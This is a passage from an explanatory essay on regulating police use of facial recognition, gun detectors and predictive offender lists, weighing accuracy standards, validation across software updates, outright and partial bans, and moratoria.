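Software updates make the problem harder. A district with 100 alerts a year would need three years to collect 300, and the vendor might update the software several times before then. A perfect record for the old version would be only indirect evidence about the new one. Districts that pooled their results could reach 300 much sooner, though they would still have to check whether their cameras and base rates were similar. Vendors could also rerun old recordings through each new version, which would quickly show if an update had made performance worse.

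### Standards or a ban?

Some harms would remain even if every alert were correct. London's live facial recognition might well meet a precision standard, but it scans millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything, and anyone who objects to being searched without suspicion would still object if the error rate fell. *Practical Approach to Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition by Law Enforcement* (2025) lists several concerns that an accuracy standard wouldn't address, including data-sharing, surveillance and the use of facial recognition for minor crimes.

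Supporters of a ban can also argue that police won't follow complicated rules. The Washington Post's investigation found many departments breaking their own rules on corroborating facial recognition matches, so adding more rules may achieve little. Worse, a certificate of compliance could persuade a council to buy a system it would otherwise have refused. It is also easier to check whether a department uses a product than whether it follows a dozen requirements.

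But police can get around bans too, as they did in Austin and San Francisco by asking neighbouring agencies to run searches for them. Under a ban, police also lose benefits such as learning about shootings that nobody reports. And without the software, they would still act on reports from frightened callers and witnesses, who also make many errors.

A ban on facial recognition can be partial. *Transparency and Policy Recommendations for Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2024), a submission from the Center for Democracy & Technology, distinguishes identifying a particular person from scanning groups of people on video. A city could prohibit scanning crowds, where the main objection is to the search itself, and regulate searches for a suspect in a serious crime, where most of the known harm came from mistakes and poor investigation.

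A moratorium is a middle course in which police could not act on a new type of alert until it had passed a silent trial and an elected body had seen the results. Permission would then expire after perhaps two years unless the force had published its outcomes. The people who want to use the system would have to prove that it is good enough. A moratorium might also keep a useful system out of service for a year, and that delay would do harm if the system would have found a wounded person in that time.

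Standards work best when someone can later find out whether an alert was right. A reviewer can check whether the object in a student's hand was a gun, so a school can count its detector's mistakes. Fingerprints can show that a face match was wrong. Forecasts about individuals are much harder to check, so the case for banning lists of predicted offenders like Pasco County's is stronger than the case for banning gun detectors.
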